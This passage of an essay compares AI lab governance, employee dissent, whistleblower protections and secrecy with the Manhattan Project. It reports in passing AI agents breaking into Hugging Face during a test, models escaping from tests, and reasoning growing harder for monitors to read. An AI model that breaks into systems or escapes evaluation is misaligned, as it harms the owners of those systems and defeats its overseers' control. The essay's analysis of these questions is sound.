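3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including ways of checking that everyone complies.

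Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the general direction.

Trump refused to slow AI down. The commentator Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. The newspaper's complaint had some basis, because Amodei insisted on keeping advanced chips from China.

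The two governments took smaller steps. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures. The accord had no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

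About 400 scientists from 34 countries objected on 13 October that voluntary promises were not enough. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. They also wanted developers to keep such models cut off from outside networks at first. These demands were much more specific than those of July, and a government could tell whether a company had met them. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens human existence.

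At the end of November several industry leaders spoke out again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people.

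David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The cost is a fair concern, especially for firms that make many small models. But it does not address the companies' argument that none of them can safely slow down alone, and small models can also be dangerous if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

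### What the employees caused

It is unclear how much of what followed the July statement resulted from it. Amodei linked to it and borrowed its title, but he had signed it himself, and the reasons he gave in September were the acceleration of AI and the Hugging Face attack. Altman was already discussing a slowdown with the White House when the statement appeared. The employees had not asked for the embedded evaluators or the accord. The hotline with China comes closest to what they wanted, but there is no good evidence that they brought it about.

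The statement probably did more to show the companies that they agreed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An executive takes less risk in proposing coordination when senior researchers at competing companies are known to want it too. The employees also gave the idea a milder name, "pacing", which Jasmine Wang of OpenAI had coined. Executives who would have avoided the word "pause" soon adopted the new term.

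Employees may have had more influence inside their companies. Shortly before Thanksgiving, according to Ya Libnan's reprint, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei partly confirmed this, saying that Anthropic had put off some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The staff's concerns may have contributed to the delay, or managers may have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

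Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks companies fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys" and leave. Such pressure is plausible when skilled researchers are scarce, but Amodei was defending his own strategy and gave no named examples. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates might praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

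Anthropic's lobbying shows why outside criticism still matters, since employees cannot object to a proposal that their company has not shown them. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that the company had circulated privately. The bill would have let only the Commerce Secretary ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would have expired after 45 days. States would also have lost much of their power to regulate AI safety. Critics attacked the draft once it became known, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

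### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He wanted companies to coordinate and suggested that they might need to temporarily stop improving their models. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reported that his announcement had more than 125 million views.

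Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees had to stay six months before they owned any. That made it hard to accuse him of trying to raise Anthropic's value, though The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that he still had equity in OpenAI. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he pledged in November to donate his equity.

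Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", but he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what some researchers fear than of anything the company had done. He also thought people in the industry used exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. Rotblat left Los Alamos after hearing that Germany was not building a bomb, but Coxon had no comparable report about his company's competitors.

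Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving and waited forty years to explain himself publicly, while Coxon reached millions of people within days. Alberto thinks Coxon brought fears about AI safety into the mainstream and prepared the public for Amodei's essay, which appeared that same week. Amodei proposed the coordination that Coxon wanted, but he rejected a halt and gave other reasons for writing. Coxon clearly won attention for his views, but it is much harder to establish whether he changed what either company did.

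### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies on a promise to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour, but this was getting harder with newer models.

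OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In posts that The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said managers blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni believed OpenAI was accusing him of leaking its secrets, which he denied.

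Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied telling the press about a new kind of model whose reasoning would be harder to read. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The company was still writing its rules for outside investigators during the METR inquiry, so Korbak could not always have known exactly what it allowed.

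Wiblin finds it suspicious that OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same hour and gave each a different reason. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the dismissals began with a leak investigation, which would explain the timing but would not show that any of the three was guilty. Because OpenAI has not said what they did, outsiders cannot tell whether it was protecting its secrets or removing people who caused it trouble. Secrecy gave Groves's officers a similar advantage over Rotblat.

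The researchers feared that former colleagues would now hesitate to speak to outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit independent evaluators and to write clear rules for working with them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, but Zvi reports that neither gives them quite as much access as employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### What the law protects

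California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing some employees for reporting that their employer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A catastrophic risk, broadly, is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

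The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training, might not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over the employee or the problem, which excludes a post on X or a conversation with METR. Korbak's case is closer to what the law protects, because he had raised concerns inside OpenAI for months about losing the ability to monitor models, but he would still have to show that those concerns met the law's standard and had led to his dismissal.

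Contracts still matter a great deal elsewhere. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. But confidentiality terms still restrict what employees can reveal, and unvested shares make it expensive to leave. Coxon had only two months to wait for his shares, while someone with several years of vesting left would lose much more by leaving.

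These limits are milder than those of 1945. A physicist who described the bomb to a newspaper could have gone to prison under the Espionage Act, and a young man who resigned could have been sent to fight. An AI researcher who gives a general warning mainly risks losing a job and money, though one who publishes technical secrets may face a lawsuit or criminal charges.

### The statement and the petition

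The 2026 statement and Szilárd's petition were both appeals by scientists to the American government, but their circumstances were very different.

| | Szilárd's petition, July 1945 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The Army kept it secret until the late 1950s | Employees published it on the first day |
| Senior signers | Eugene Wigner and a few managers, but no head of a laboratory | A chief executive, several founders and chief scientists |
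| Share of staff | About three in ten at the Met Lab | Perhaps a tenth at OpenAI |
| Addressee | The President, who never received it | The US government and, in effect, the public |
| Demand | No atomic attack unless Japan had refused published terms | Tools for a slowdown that might become necessary |
| Retaliation | Groves wanted a case against Szilárd, but there is little evidence about other signers | No known punishment for signing |

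The shares are rough. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signers at OpenAI, which has several thousand employees. Many of those employees work in sales, law or administration, while the Chicago figure counts mainly scientists. The share among OpenAI's researchers alone would be a fairer comparison, and it was probably higher.

The signers' seniority helped the statement get attention but made it a weaker sign of dissent. Szilárd's signers were challenging a plan that the heads of their laboratories had supported. In 2026 one company's chief executive signed and another company helped with the wording, so employees could sign without opposing management. The appeal by Google and OpenAI staff over military use looks more like Szilárd's petition, since its signers wanted to stop their employers from accepting terms the government was then demanding. The unnamed employees who wanted their companies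 to stop training new models in November also look more like Szilárd's signers.

The 1945 petition's signers asked for something that Truman could have granted or refused within three weeks. By contrast, a government can support "an international effort" for years without slowing anything, and an official could already cite the hotline with China as a beginning. The mild wording attracted more than a thousand signatures, but also made it hard to say what would count as a refusal.

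OpenAI had endorsed the statement, so it had little reason to punish anyone for signing. In both periods, the people who got into trouble had gone outside the usual channels or, according to their employers, mishandled sensitive information. Szilárd had already infuriated Groves by going to see Byrnes. Korbak says managers told him that OpenAI was dismissing him over his dealings with an investigator it had invited in, but he believes the real reason was his safety warnings.

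## Where AI labs resemble the Manhattan Project and where they differ

In 1945 the same government employed the physicists, censored them and owned what they built, so Groves could delay Szilárd's petition without anyone outside knowing it existed. No AI company has that much power over its staff. But like the wartime laboratories, AI companies have gathered many of a field's best people into a few places and let a few managers make the final decisions. The Manhattan Project is a useful precedent for these companies to the extent that its effects came from gathering experts together rather than from the war.

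### Who decides

A handful of people decide when to release the most capable AI models, just as a handful decided how to use the bomb. Gibbons compares the power of the labs' chief executives with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Both arrangements make people uneasy. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority, and *The New Yorker* reported that one of Sam Altman's former colleagues did not consider him "the guy who should have his finger on the button".

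Gibbons sees a large difference in what restrains presidents and AI executives. Voters elect a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch. AI executives are unelected and answer to investors. But she is describing today's nuclear system. In July 1945, voters had not elected Truman president, and most of Congress and the public didn't know about the bomb, so they could not object to its use. An AI chief executive may be less accountable than a president, but the public knows far more about what AI companies are doing than it knew about the bomb.

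Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings polar opposites because the government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. The government did oversee the project, but refugee physicists and a British report had to push it to start, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. Ownership is a clearer difference. The government paid for the bomb and owned it, so it did not need the scientists' consent to use it. Today it has to buy AI from companies that can refuse its terms, as Anthropic did.

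Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees funding as the main difference. A state at war paid for the bomb, while AI depends on private investors, debt and share prices. Tooze cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Abruptly stopping AI development might well do so, since investors have already paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. Past spending also put pressure on officials in 1945, when James Byrnes told Szilárd that Congress would want results for its two billion dollars, but Byrnes had no personal financial stake in the bomb.

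The scientists of 1945 had to persuade one man, who could have stopped the bombing with an order. An AI researcher who persuades the head of one company may achieve little if the others carry on. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Poneman says it is too late for governments to monopolize the technology. Governments could still regulate it, but the US government has mostly made requests. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to let officials review powerful models 30 days before release, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026).

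### Whether staff can leave

A physicist who disliked the Army's plans in 1944 could ask to go back to a university or to radar work, but no other American employer was building a bomb. AI researchers can join a competitor, often for more money. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid this. Philbrick (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic early in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety.

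Coxon's case also shows how few employers there are to choose from. Ferguson counts about five leading American companies, all racing one another. Coxon tried two and was satisfied with neither. Someone who wants to work on the most capable models under stricter rules may not find an employer that has such rules.

Leaving a lab can also speed up the race. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and it became one of OpenAI's chief competitors. Similarly, Teller's quarrel with Los Alamos led the government to open a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, although Teller wanted more work on weapons and Anthropic's founders wanted more caution.

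If the most worried researchers leave, the colleagues who remain are less likely to object to the next decision, though nobody has measured how large this effect is. But a company that fears losing people may change its conduct to keep them. Groves had to make concessions mainly when he was recruiting, while an AI company has to worry about its researchers' opinion of it all the time. The threat to leave therefore gives AI researchers more influence over their own company than the Manhattan Project's scientists had over the Army, but little influence over the pace of the whole field.

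### What gets used

In August 1945 the United States had only one or two atomic bombs ready at a time, and each could be used only once. An AI company can run one model for millions of customers and release its successor within months. Customers use the model to write letters, check contracts or look for weaknesses in software, and the same general ability can serve an army or a criminal. Like AI, nuclear technology has both peaceful and destructive uses, but uranium requires different plants and devices for each.

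Gibbons borrows the Defense Department's term "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under the government's control. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, companies should guard them as strictly as governments guard warheads, but she doubts this is possible once the models have spread. Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies earn money by spreading their product widely, so a company that guarded its models this strictly would have to give up most of its customers. Companies do sometimes limit who gets a model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 so that trusted organizations could repair weaknesses in their systems.

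Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb corresponds to several decisions at an AI company. Managers decide whether to let a model help build the next one, how to test it, who may use it and for what, and whether to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Employees who lose one argument may win the next, whereas Szilárd had three weeks and one chance to influence Truman's decision. But each decision at an AI company is smaller, and when a company releases several models a year, it is hard to organize a petition against any one of them.

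The Franck Report and the petition both dealt with the bomb's use because a finished bomb would do nothing until somebody dropped it. AI can do harm earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had decided to release anything. Rules that covered only release or military use would not have applied to that attack.

### What can leak

Soviet spies brought home a detailed design for a bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and factories to make one. An AI company has several things worth taking, and they differ in how much a competitor must add:

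- research methods, which an employee can carry in his head to the next job;
- designs for chips and data centres, which are useful only to someone who can build them;
- model weights, which are a finished product that needs only chips to run;
- the model's answers, which a competitor can collect as a customer.

In the best-known criminal case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors said that from 2022 he had copied confidential files about the AI chips in Google's data centres and the systems that join thousands of them into a supercomputer, while secretly working with companies in China. Google took more than a year to find out. The files were closer to George Koval's plant layouts than to Klaus Fuchs's bomb design, since anyone who had them would still have needed the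 chips, a lot of money and engineers who could assemble the system.

A company can train its model to imitate a competitor's without using a spy. It sends the competitor's model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These accusations come from competitors and do not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from the answers. The American companies also face a similar complaint, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. Still, an AI company cannot keep secret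 the answers it sells, whereas Groves never had to give outsiders access to the bomb.

Stolen weights would be worse for the company, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Hatz's review, Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium as a point of control, but note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen weights can be copied for free. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to one that nuclear arms control has handled before, if they focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in time.

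By releasing products, AI companies also deliberately show competitors that the technology works. Ord counts the same kind of knowledge, that a bomb was feasible, among the most important secrets of the Manhattan Project. A government that did not know this risked spending a fortune and getting nothing, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima removed the doubt.

### Four months and four years

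Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models of any kind by about four months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. The first figure is a gap in capability between models, and the second is the time between two countries' first tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much faster or slower AI secrets leak than atomic ones did.

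The Soviet figure is the time between two explosions, including the years spent finding ore and building reactors. Epoch's figure is the typical delay before an open-weight model matches a level of ability that another model has already reached. The companies that build those open-weight models already have chips, data and experienced staff. A fairer comparison would count the Soviet delay from when the Soviet Union had a working reactor, which would make it much shorter.

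The four-month lag of open-weight models does not measure leaks either, because their developers learn from published research, hire from competitors and make their own discoveries. Some also sell closed models and choose which ones to give away, so part of the lag is a business decision. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, so the gap between what laboratories have and what the public can download may be longer than a comparison of released models suggests.

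Even for nuclear weapons, the lag was not always four years. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union was one to three years behind the United States with the hydrogen bomb, depending on which test counts, and one year behind with intercontinental missiles. Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the United States did, France fifteen years after and China nineteen.

When the Soviet Union caught up in 1949, one more government had the bomb, whereas anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model that catches up with the closed ones, including people whom no government would trust with a weapon. But an open model that matches a closed model's score may not match all its abilities, and the closed models will have improved again by then. If AI is speeding up its own development, a four-month lead could become a large one.

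### How far experts agree on the danger

Physicists at first disagreed enormously about how much uranium a bomb would need. According to Ord, Francis Perrin in Paris estimated in May 1939 that an explosive chain reaction would need 44 tons, or 13 if a reflector kept the neutrons in. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and arrived at "a pound or two". In 1941 the British MAUD report predicted that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb held five or six times as much and was about four times as powerful. The American plants for uranium-235 cost more than 40 times the British estimate, but the experts had a good idea of the danger four years in advance.

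They could agree because they had a theory to calculate with and measurements to correct it. The same was true of whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a more frightening question that Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* says some of the project's scientists raised in 1942. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared how fast nuclear reactions in the air could release energy with how fast the air would lose it. They found that the air would lose energy faster, so the reaction could not sustain itself.

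The article argues that people who warn of catastrophe from AI, such as Dario Amodei with his warning about a swarm of AI agents, should show similar discipline. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but the 1942 example supports a stricter demand on the people building AI. The physicists had to satisfy themselves that a bomb would not set the air on fire before they set one off, rather than wait for somebody to prove that it would. No AI company can do an equivalent calculation, because no accepted theory predicts how a much more capable model will behave.

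AI experts disagree about the danger itself, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun do, and about what kind of danger it is. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking, and suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison. The critics in Hatz's review contrast this lack of consensus with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. So does a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which appeared in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*. It says AI has had no such decisive moment, and that recent incidents in which models escaped from tests did too little damage to create lasting political pressure.

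In 1945 scientists could tell officials roughly what the bomb would do to a city and argue only about what should follow. AI researchers first have to show that the danger exists, and an official who dislikes their warning can find a distinguished expert who rejects it. But agreement about the physics did not settle policy. Franck's group and the Scientific Panel expected opposite political results from the same explosion, and in 1946 governments failed to agree on controls even though they all knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

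### Who is left to check

The Manhattan Project and other war work employed so many physicists that few informed people remained outside, and those few could not see what the project was doing. A senator who wanted a second opinion on a demonstration of the bomb in June 1945 would have had nobody outside the project to ask. AI companies have also drawn many researchers away from universities, with high pay and more computing power than a university can afford. But universities, nonprofits such as METR, government institutes and competing companies still employ people who understand the technology. They can test any released model and examine the internals of open-weight ones.

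To study models that a company has not released, outsiders depend on an invitation and on the company's rules about what they may see and repeat. Those rules came into dispute when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak. According to Homeland Security Newswire, most people have to trust the builders' own account of what frontier models can do. Outsiders are therefore poorly placed to judge whether a company should keep training its next model, though they are well placed to find faults in one already on sale.

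Working outside a laboratory doesn't make an expert independent either. *Strange Stability* (2026), a discussion of the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of that name, describes Cold War experts who advised the government, campaigned for arms control in public and worked for weapons makers in private. Ord thinks Roosevelt should have asked the scientists for written policy advice, without having to follow it, much as the government later did with the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That would have been better than telling them to keep quiet, but Wilson's history is a reason to ask who else pays the adviser. The same concern applies to AI evaluators who take consulting fees from the companies or hope to work for them.

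### The argument over the analogy

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written by Martin and Halina around 2019, is the best-known case against the comparison. Several of its points are now outdated.

| The Manhattan Project | AI as they saw it | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists understood the principles before the project began | Nobody understood the principles of intelligence | Models have become far more capable without an agreed theory |
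| The problem was clear, and one test would show success | Researchers did not agree on what would count as general intelligence | They still do not agree |
| War gathered the experts behind a single goal | Companies had many different, profitable goals | A few companies are pursuing general systems, in competition |
| A wartime state spent $2 billion, or about $30 billion in today's money | No AI project came near that | Anthropic planned a share sale that could value it at nearly $1 trillion |
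| Fear of a Nazi bomb made the work urgent | Concerns about AI were much weaker | Officials talk of a race with China, and some developers fear their own product |

Martin and Halina thought only a rich state, probably at war, could pay for a project on the scale of the bomb. Private investors have shown otherwise, though a company's stock market value is different from its spending. They also warned that a crash programme would be a risky investment while the principles remained unknown. Investors may still do badly, but progress has been rapid without the theory. Their second point has held up better. No single experiment will show AI companies that they have finished, as the Trinity test showed everyone present that the bomb worked.

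They accept only one likeness, that technical experts have little say in how others use what they build. They cite the Franck Report and describe it as opposing military use, although it opposed only a surprise attack. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues instead that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral responsibility. Each view fits part of the record. The Manhattan Project's scientists failed to change the plans for the bomb in July 1945, but a few months later they helped defeat the May–Johnson bill.

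Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal while people argued over who should control it, until regulation made it work on a large scale. The comparison suits a technology that spreads through the whole economy, but it is less useful for thinking about the fear that one system might escape its makers' control, which nobody had about the grid.

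Hatz replies to such critics that an analogy can be useful without being close. In the 43 works she reviewed, she finds that writers use it in three ways. They borrow vocabulary, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. They warn against policies that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. They also use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international ownership of uranium mines. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, borrow nuclear vocabulary for their proposal of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They suggest that each great power could deter the others from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their data centres, as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate.

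Her defence is persuasive as an account of how people think, but it sets the analogy an easy test. She counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out to be unsuitable for AI, so likenesses and differences both count in the analogy's favour. She also selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely. Nearly all the writers she reviewed had therefore already decided that the comparison was worth making. The review cannot show whether the borrowed ideas have led to better policy than scholars would have reached without them.

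Gibbons is more worried about how officials use the comparison. The commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 cited the project's urgency. Trump's Executive Order 14363 of November 2025 described its AI effort as comparable to the project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. Gibbons instead wants the government to have more time to deal with the risks. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) takes the lesson to be talent and steady funding for research. People seem to choose the part of the history that supports what they already want, which is a good reason to ask which feature of the project an argument depends on.

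Tooze objects instead that historical analogies console people. Everyone knows that the bomb did not destroy the world, so he thinks they underestimate how new the present situation may be. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, takes no such comfort from the bomb's history. He sees AI developers giving much the same reasons for carrying on as the bomb's builders gave, and concludes that somebody will almost certainly build a superintelligent AI if it is possible. But the Manhattan Project is only one case. The *Foreign Affairs* essay lists governments that gave up nuclear weapons programs, among them Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, South Korea and Taiwan under American pressure, and South Africa after it had built six warheads. Their circumstances may not recur, but these decisions show that similar reasons for building a weapon did not always prevail.

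Ord's use of the comparison is the most modest and the easiest to defend. He acknowledges that the new technologies are not weapons, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies may take the place of national programmes. He asks readers to treat the bomb's history as another traveller's account of "a nearby land", not as a map. Five powers attempted a bomb during the war, so he can also compare several programmes instead of relying only on the successful one. His estimate of how fast secrets leak is less cautious, because it rests mostly on Soviet spying.

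### Concentration without the war

The Manhattan Project brought its experts together during a world war, under army command and laws that made the work secret. AI companies mostly lack these conditions. No experiment can separate the effects of these conditions, but some of the project's laboratories, and some foreign programmes, had one condition without another.

Fuchs could learn so much because the project brought the bomb's designers together and they had to explain their work to one another. The war did not create that need, so an AI company whose researchers share code and results faces the same trade-off between speed and security even in peacetime. Concentrating scientists in the project also left fewer people outside it who could check the work, though the draft and the demand for radar made the shortage worse.

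Manhattan Project scientists began to lobby Congress in October 1945, when the bomb was no longer secret. Most of them were still at the same Army-run sites, so working there together does not explain their earlier silence. It helped them organize, because colleagues who already knew one another could form an association within weeks. OpenAI's staff used the same advantage in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman.

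The war did not by itself require the government to shut scientists out of policy. Ord points out that Britain was also at war and working in secret, but its scientists advised on how to use the weapon. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt this in 1941, and Roosevelt decided not to follow the British example. Bush's diaries show that he particularly wanted to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. An AI company could make the same choice without a war or an army, by leaving release decisions to a few executives and telling researchers to keep to their research.

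Isolating the scientists was also a choice, since a programme could gather its experts without putting them behind a fence in the desert. According to Ord, the main Soviet laboratory was in Moscow, and its secrecy was so loose that when the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost looking for it, a child directed him to the place over the fence "where they're making the atomic bomb". Ord suggests that the Soviets had less to fear from spies because they were behind. Soviet scientists were still hardly free to criticize their government.

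The war largely explains why so few people left, since it supplied an enemy and the threat of the draft. When peace came, many of the scientists went back to their universities. Some of those who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in early 1950 agreed to do so after fighting began in Korea. But the war does not explain everything. The Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories worked for the same Army against the same enemy, yet the pressure of the work and the director's attitude strongly affected who spoke up. Both influences also exist in any company with a deadline and a persuasive leader.

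Secrecy law was another source of the penalties. In 1954 the United States was at peace and Oppenheimer had left Los Alamos years before, but the government could still end his career as an adviser by withdrawing his clearance. Most AI researchers do not need a clearance, so an employer who dismisses them cannot keep them out of the field. A government programme of the kind the commission proposed in 2024 could change this. If it put the leading researchers under one employer and classified their results, they would face several of the conditions of 1945 even without a war.
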